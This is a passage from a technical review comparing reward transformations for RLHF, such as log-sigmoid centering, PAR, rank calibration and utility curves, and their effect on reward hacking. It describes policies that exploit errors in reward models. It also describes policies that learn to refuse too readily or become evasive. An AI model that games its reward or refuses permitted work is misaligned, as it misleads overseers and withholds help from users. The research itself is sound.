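Combining raw rewards also led to worse reward hacking than training on one reward alone. Training pushed the policy toward very high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. To keep its helpfulness score up as well, the policy exploited errors in the helpfulness reward model more than a policy trained only for helpfulness did. The log-sigmoid transformation should prevent this failure.

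However, the absolute ceiling can't explain the results at large distances. Wang and colleagues reached those distances with the transformed sum by lowering γ to about 0.014. At γ = 1, a response can gain at most a factor of 2 over one that matches the reference on a given property. At γ = 0.014, that limit rises to about 2⁷⁰, which is too high to restrain anything, so the benefit must come from the declining slope.

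The PPO result is limited as evidence about safety because all the training prompts came from the helpfulness data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited both sets in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found that conversations in the helpfulness set tend to be about topics like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmlessness set contains far more slurs and talk of crime. The combined policies were therefore trained to be harmless mostly on prompts where harm was unlikely, and the harmlessness reward model was scoring conversations unlike those it was trained on.

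Wang and colleagues made this choice because Bai and colleagues had found that the two goals conflicted. Bai and colleagues' policies learned to refuse too readily, so the team had to add more helpfulness prompts to compensate. Wang and colleagues suggest that summing transformed rewards makes such adjustments unnecessary. They may be right, but a run with only helpfulness prompts doesn't test this. The obvious test is to train on a mixture of ordinary and provocative prompts, then check whether the policy still answers the ordinary ones and refuses the provocative ones.

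The other choice is the references, which Wang and colleagues set by hand. They raised the helpfulness reference for PPO after seeing that the weighted sum worked best with more weight on helpfulness. For best-of-k, the references were the SFT medians, which were also the thresholds in the test, so the transformed sum's target closely matched the measure of success. The baseline also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose its weight based on its results on that measure. They say their references are probably not optimal, so better ones might widen the gap.

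### Centering and the log-sigmoid on their own

The ICML version of the paper adds a helpfulness experiment that tests the two steps of the transformation separately. In one run, Wang and colleagues subtracted the reference but left out the log-sigmoid. In another, they applied the log-sigmoid to the raw reward.

Subtracting the reference made no difference. It doesn't change the best policy, but it could have helped in practice by making the training signal less noisy. PPO already reduces noise in a similar way, by training a second network to predict the reward and learning from the difference between prediction and outcome, so there was probably little noise left for the subtraction to remove.

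The log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. Leaving out the reference is the same as setting it to 0 for every prompt, but 0 has no particular meaning in a Bradley–Terry reward. Suppose one prompt's scores are around 4 and another's are around −4, only because the reward model happened to place them there. The log-sigmoid's slope is about 0.02 for the first prompt and 0.98 for the second. The first prompt then has almost no effect on training, however poor its responses are, while the second has almost exactly the effect it would have in ordinary RLHF.

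One could also set the zero point of the reward scale earlier, while training the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison toward a sum of zero, which makes scores more comparable between prompts. With this penalty, a reference of 0 would mean roughly "as good as an average response in the data." This standard is lower than the one Wang and colleagues recommend, but it is better than an arbitrary zero.

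The experiment shows that the reference is essential to the method. It provides less evidence that the logarithm is essential, because it doesn't test any other curve that flattens above the reference. A simple cap at r_ref might have worked as well.

### How far to trust the judges

The T5-XXL judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models it was used to evaluate. If crowdworkers tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, both models would learn that preference, and the judge would miss the reward model's mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking in PPO-trained policies with a prompted PaLM 2 judge than with T5-XXL, and concluded that a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model can overestimate performance. T5-XXL can still catch errors that come from the small size of T5-base. In the same study, its scores sometimes fell while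 the training reward kept rising.

Neither reward model is especially accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often each one picked the reply that crowdworkers had preferred in held-out helpfulness comparisons. T5-base models averaged 66.7% and T5-XXL reached 71.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall is due to the labels, since Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. A reward model this unreliable gives a policy many errors to exploit, so the experiment is a demanding test of a remedy for reward hacking. The unreliability may also make the benefit larger than it would be with a better reward model.

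A more serious problem is that the harmlessness labels often favor replies that fail to answer. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the replies labeled as the harmless choice in the data and judged only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. A reward model can still learn from such pairs which of two replies does less harm, but it also learns to favor failures to answer, as does T5-XXL. A higher harmlessness score from either model could therefore mean that the policy is more careful or only that it is less responsive.

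The prompted PaLM 2 judge avoids most of these problems because it was not given the preference labels, and its agreement with T5-XXL is the best evidence that the single-reward gains are real. But it belongs to the same model family as the policy, and Wang and colleagues asked it which response was more helpful or more harmless without defining either word. More importantly, they used it only in the single-reward experiments, so the combined results, where the transformation made the larger difference, depend on T5-XXL alone.

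## How has the method fared in later work?

Later researchers have mostly kept a reward that flattens above some reference level, but have changed the curve, the reference or both. Fu and colleagues compared LSC directly with their own method, PAR. LSC scored well below PAR by the end of training, although its best intermediate model scored slightly higher than PAR's.

### A direct test against PAR

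PAR trains on σ(r − r_ref), which is LSC without the logarithm. By default, Fu and colleagues sample ten reference responses per prompt from the SFT model and average the ten probabilities. They built both the policy and the reward model from Gemma2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, using about 33,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model agreed with held-out preferences about 70% of the time, close to the accuracy of the 2024 T5 models.

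They then ran PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts) with each of several rewards. They compared the resulting models with the SFT model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of instructions, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge. The win rates below are length-controlled, meaning they adjust for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint |
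|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw reward, clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| WARM (a reward model made by averaging the weights of five) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Min-max (raw reward, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

These figures are from the January 2026 version of the paper. A later version keeps the one-epoch results but omits the best-checkpoint ones.

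Training on the raw reward ruined the model, which responded to a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". LSC did far less damage. Its final model was slightly worse than the SFT model on AlpacaEval but better on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On MT-Bench, LSC scored 4.8 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for the SFT model and 5.1 for PAR.

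For the last column, Fu and colleagues evaluated each policy ten times during the epoch and kept the version with the highest win rate on their own test set. LSC's lead of 2.8 points over PAR is too small to mean much, because AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts and each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points. More importantly, every method, including the raw reward, produced a good model at some point, and the methods differed mainly in how long the model stayed good. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR doesn't improve peak performance, but say it gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop training. That is valuable when developers have no trustworthy judge to pick the best checkpoint.

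They also confirmed one of Wang and colleagues' findings. A single reference response worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid with no reference did much worse.

### Why LSC fell behind

Fu and colleagues argue that every reward model has a threshold above which its scores stop tracking quality. In their setup it was around 6. Scores for policies trained on the raw reward, the clipped reward and LSC rose above it, and those policies' win rates fell. Scores for policies trained with PAR and min-max stayed below it.

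They also argue that very large rewards make the task harder for the critic, the network that PPO trains to predict the reward, and that the critic's errors then destabilize the policy. They conclude that a reward should be bounded. LSC has no lower bound, so a few terrible responses can still produce large negative values.

Two theorems support this argument, but neither settles the choice between PAR and LSC. Under the first, if every per-token reward is between −1 and 1, the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor applied to later rewards. In the experiments d was 1, which makes this limit infinite, but the underlying point holds because a final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4. Under the second, σ(r − r_ref) gives the least noisy training signal among all rewards that equal it on average. This covers only noisier versions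 of the sigmoid and excludes the log-sigmoid, which has a different average.

The formulas suggest another explanation. PAR's slope is LSC's slope multiplied by σ(r − r_ref), the probability of beating the reference. Three points below the reference, the slope is 0.05 for PAR and 0.95 for LSC. At the reference, it is 0.25 for PAR and 0.50 for LSC, and three points above, it is about 0.05 for both. If both used the same reference, the two methods would therefore discourage very high scores almost equally.

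But PAR took its reference from ordinary SFT responses, while LSC used the estimated 85th percentile of SFT scores, as Wang and colleagues had for helpfulness. If the SFT scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, LSC's reference is about 2.1 points above the mean. For a response 3 points above the mean, LSC then has a slope of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for PAR with a reference at the mean. LSC's slope would also be 0.05 if it used the mean. The higher reference may therefore explain part of LSC's poor result, but Fu and colleagues didn't run LSC with PAR's reference to test this.

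One of their other experiments fits this explanation. They tried a sigmoid bounded on both sides but centered 3 points above the reference, σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)). The policy learned slowly at first and showed reward hacking later, as the bound took effect too late to prevent it. This curve is also three times as steep as PAR's, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of centering the curve at the reference.

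A more basic difference from the 2024 experiments is that Fu and colleagues compared policies after equal amounts of training, while Wang and colleagues compared them at equal KL distances from the SFT model. Fu and colleagues also used the same KL weight of 0.005 for every method, about a quarter of the lowest weight Wang and colleagues used with the transformed helpfulness reward. If every method eventually moves the policy too far from the SFT model, a method that moves it faster will look worse after equal training.

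The strong result for min-max suggests that the reward's scale matters. Min-max divides the reward by its range without flattening it, which has roughly the same effect as keeping the raw reward and raising the KL weight. If the scores span 20 points, for example, a KL weight of 0.005 acts like one of 0.1. Fu and colleagues found separately that raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw reward improved the win rate. Some of PAR's advantage over LSC may also come from its smaller scale, since its slope at the reference is half of LSC's.

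### Ranks instead of scores

Balashankar and colleagues discard the gaps between scores and keep only the ranking. For each prompt, they sample 100 responses from the SFT model. They then replace a new response's reward with q, the share of those samples it beats, counting ties as half.

In the wine stain example, the SFT model gives A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, so their values of q are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95. C would keep its 0.95 whether the reward model scored it 3.1, 5 or 500, because distorting the reward doesn't affect the method as long as the order of the responses stays the same. The method also doesn't need to assume that scores follow a normal distribution, an assumption Wang and colleagues made when estimating their references. However, a response barely better than its rivals gets the same credit as one that is far better, and a response that already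 beats all 100 samples can gain nothing more.

A second function turns q into the training reward. Wang and colleagues derive their function from what counts as a good response, while Balashankar and colleagues choose theirs based on how the model will be used. Exponential functions of q suit systems that draw several responses and keep one. If users see a single response, q itself maximizes the win rate for a given KL penalty, and log q is almost as good.

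Their calculations also show that log q, a curve shaped like the log-sigmoid, does better than q when an attacker samples several responses and keeps the worst, though not as well as the exponential.

They tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, using PaLM 2 models. With single responses, training on q gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL distance than the alternatives on both Anthropic tasks, and matched the best of them on summarization. When the system kept the best of four responses, the exponential version improved on the best competing method by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. When an attacker kept the worst of four, it improved harmlessness by up to 5%. The competing methods included PPO on the raw reward and several that imitate best-of-k, but not LSC, so these results don't show whether ranks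 work better than a log-sigmoid.

In a separate test of reward hacking, Balashankar and colleagues altered the preference data by adding "Sure" to the start of preferred helpful responses and a stock refusal to the start of preferred harmless ones. They then evaluated the reward models on data where the same phrases marked the worse response. The calibrated models kept more of their accuracy than the uncalibrated ones. Converting scores to ranks can't change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so the improvement must come from some other part of how they trained the calibrated models.

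### A curve from economics

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economics of diminishing returns. The first loaf of bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person, and each additional loaf is worth less. Economists formalize this in the Inada conditions, which are requirements on the shape of a utility function. Chirag Nagpal, the second author, also worked on the LSC paper.

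In the version they recommend, the transformed reward is

u = log(r − τ + 1) when r is above τ, and u = β(r − τ) when it is below,

where τ is the score that counts as satisfactory and β sets the penalty for falling short. Like LSC, this curve is straight below a threshold and flattens above it, but it flattens much more slowly and has no ceiling. Three points above the threshold its slope is 0.25, compared with 0.05 for LSC. Below the threshold, their chosen β of 2 makes the slope about twice LSC's.

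Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Anthropic's data, transforming only the harmlessness reward and adding the raw helpfulness reward to it. They compared this policy with one trained on the sum of the two raw rewards. A language model judged the two policies equally harmless on 55% of prompts and the new policy more harmless on 75% of the rest. The two were about even on helpfulness, with the new policy winning 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

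Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Without the flattening, the policy still won 65% of untied comparisons with the baseline on harmlessness, and it did better on helpfulness, winning 60%. Without the steeper penalty, the policy became evasive and won only 7% of untied comparisons on helpfulness. The second setting is closer to LSC, since its reward curve has a slope of 1 below the threshold and flattens above it. But it's a poor test of LSC, because the helpfulness reward was untransformed and the threshold was 0 for every prompt.

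Wang and colleagues use a separate reference for each prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer a single threshold chosen by experiment, which they call more principled and scalable. That claim is hard to accept for Bradley–Terry rewards, which have no common zero across prompts. Both Wang and colleagues and Fu and colleagues got worse results without the reference. The method was sensitive to the threshold. In one set of runs that transformed the helpfulness reward, moving τ from −5 to −3 to 0 changed the helpfulness win rate from 49% to 15% to 59%. These swings suggest that chance differences between runs may account for part of the reported effects.

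### When training divides by the spread

All the methods so far assume that a small difference in reward leads to a small change in the policy. This isn't true of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

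advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three responses to an easy prompt score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. Their LSC utilities are −0.018, −0.007 and −0.002, which are rightly almost equal because all three responses are good enough. But their standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.4, 0.4 and 1.0. Three responses to a hard prompt that score 6, 5 and 4 points below the reference get advantages of −1.2, 0.0 and 1.2. Training therefore pushes about as hard on the easy prompt as on the hard one, so it still rewards the policy for raising scores that are already high, and the extra attention to poor responses is lost.

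Under GRPO, the transformation still changes the relative spacing of responses within a group. If the developers add several transformed rewards before computing the advantages, the sum still favors responses that do well on every property, because GRPO divides the whole sum by one number. But GRPO removes the signal that a prompt no longer needs work.

Fu and colleagues tried PAR with GRPO, using groups of five. PAR did slightly better than the raw reward late in training, but neither showed reward hacking, and they attribute this to the absence of a critic. They also point out that GRPO cancels any linear rescaling, so min-max rescaling has no effect.

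Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, tackle the problem directly. They want to strengthen one attribute of generated images or videos, such as an oil-painting style, without damaging the rest. Their reward is

−η·log(1 + e^((T − R)/η)), which equals η·log σ((R − T)/η).

This is the LSC formula with an adjustable width η, which controls how gradually the curve flattens. R comes from a classifier they trained on real images or videos with and without the attribute. Its output is the log-odds that the attribute is present, so zero means even odds and no separate reference is needed for each prompt. They set the target T at the 75th percentile of the scores for real examples with the attribute, and η at about half the interquartile range of those scores. The reference therefore comes from real data,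 whereas in the 2024 helpfulness experiments it came from the SFT model's own output.

Weng and colleagues stop GRPO from undoing the flattening by replacing the group's standard deviation with a number that stays fixed during each stage of training. This number is a typical spread, which they estimate at the start of the stage. As a group's scores approach the target, its reward differences shrink, and so do the updates. They also raise the target in steps, starting from scores that the generator already reaches when prompted for the attribute, because a fixed target might be too far away at first.

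They report that this version of GRPO strengthened the target attribute more than the standard version for this type of generator did, and added less of it to images or videos when it wasn't requested. The two versions also differ in reward and training schedule, so the comparison can't show how much the fixed scale contributes. When they trained the generator directly on the reward's gradient, which avoids interference from group normalization, the bounded reward balanced the attribute and visual quality better than maximizing the raw score did.

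### With or without the logarithm

The logarithm in LSC may not be a mistake, despite PAR's success, because a plain sigmoid can weaken the learning signal. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) train video generators to produce more realistic motion, using a reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real videos from generated ones. They use its raw log-odds instead of applying a sigmoid, which would flatten the reward when the discriminator is confident.

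The sigmoid flattens at both ends. If the discriminator gives one generated video log-odds of −6 and a better one −5, the sigmoid assigns them 0.002 and 0.007, a difference that leaves almost nothing to learn from. The log-sigmoid would preserve nearly the whole 1-point difference. PAR mostly avoids this problem because its reference is a typical SFT response, so training starts near the steepest part of the curve. With a demanding reference, such as a canned refusal for harmlessness, many early responses could fall on the flat part at the bottom, so the logarithm would be useful. Ye and colleagues control reward hacking without a curve that flattens at the top, by clipping the log-odds to a fixed range and continually retraining the discriminator on new output.

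With several rewards, the natural extension of PAR is to multiply the probabilities, while LSC adds their logarithms. The two methods rank responses identically but affect training differently. Suppose a response has a 5% chance of being helpful and a 5% chance of being harmless. Doubling the chance of being helpful raises the product by only 0.0025. If the response were 95% likely to be harmless, the same improvement would raise the product by 0.0475, nineteen times as much. The sum of logarithms rises by 0.69 in both cases.

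Multiplying the judgments concentrates training on responses that fail on one property and do well on the others, and gives little direction when a response fails on everything. If the judgments are independent, the average product is the share of responses that are good on every property. Summing the logarithms of the judgments still trains the model to improve the worst responses, but a few near-certain failures can dominate the average. GRPO narrows this difference because dividing by the group's spread magnifies small gaps between products, as it does between saturated rewards.
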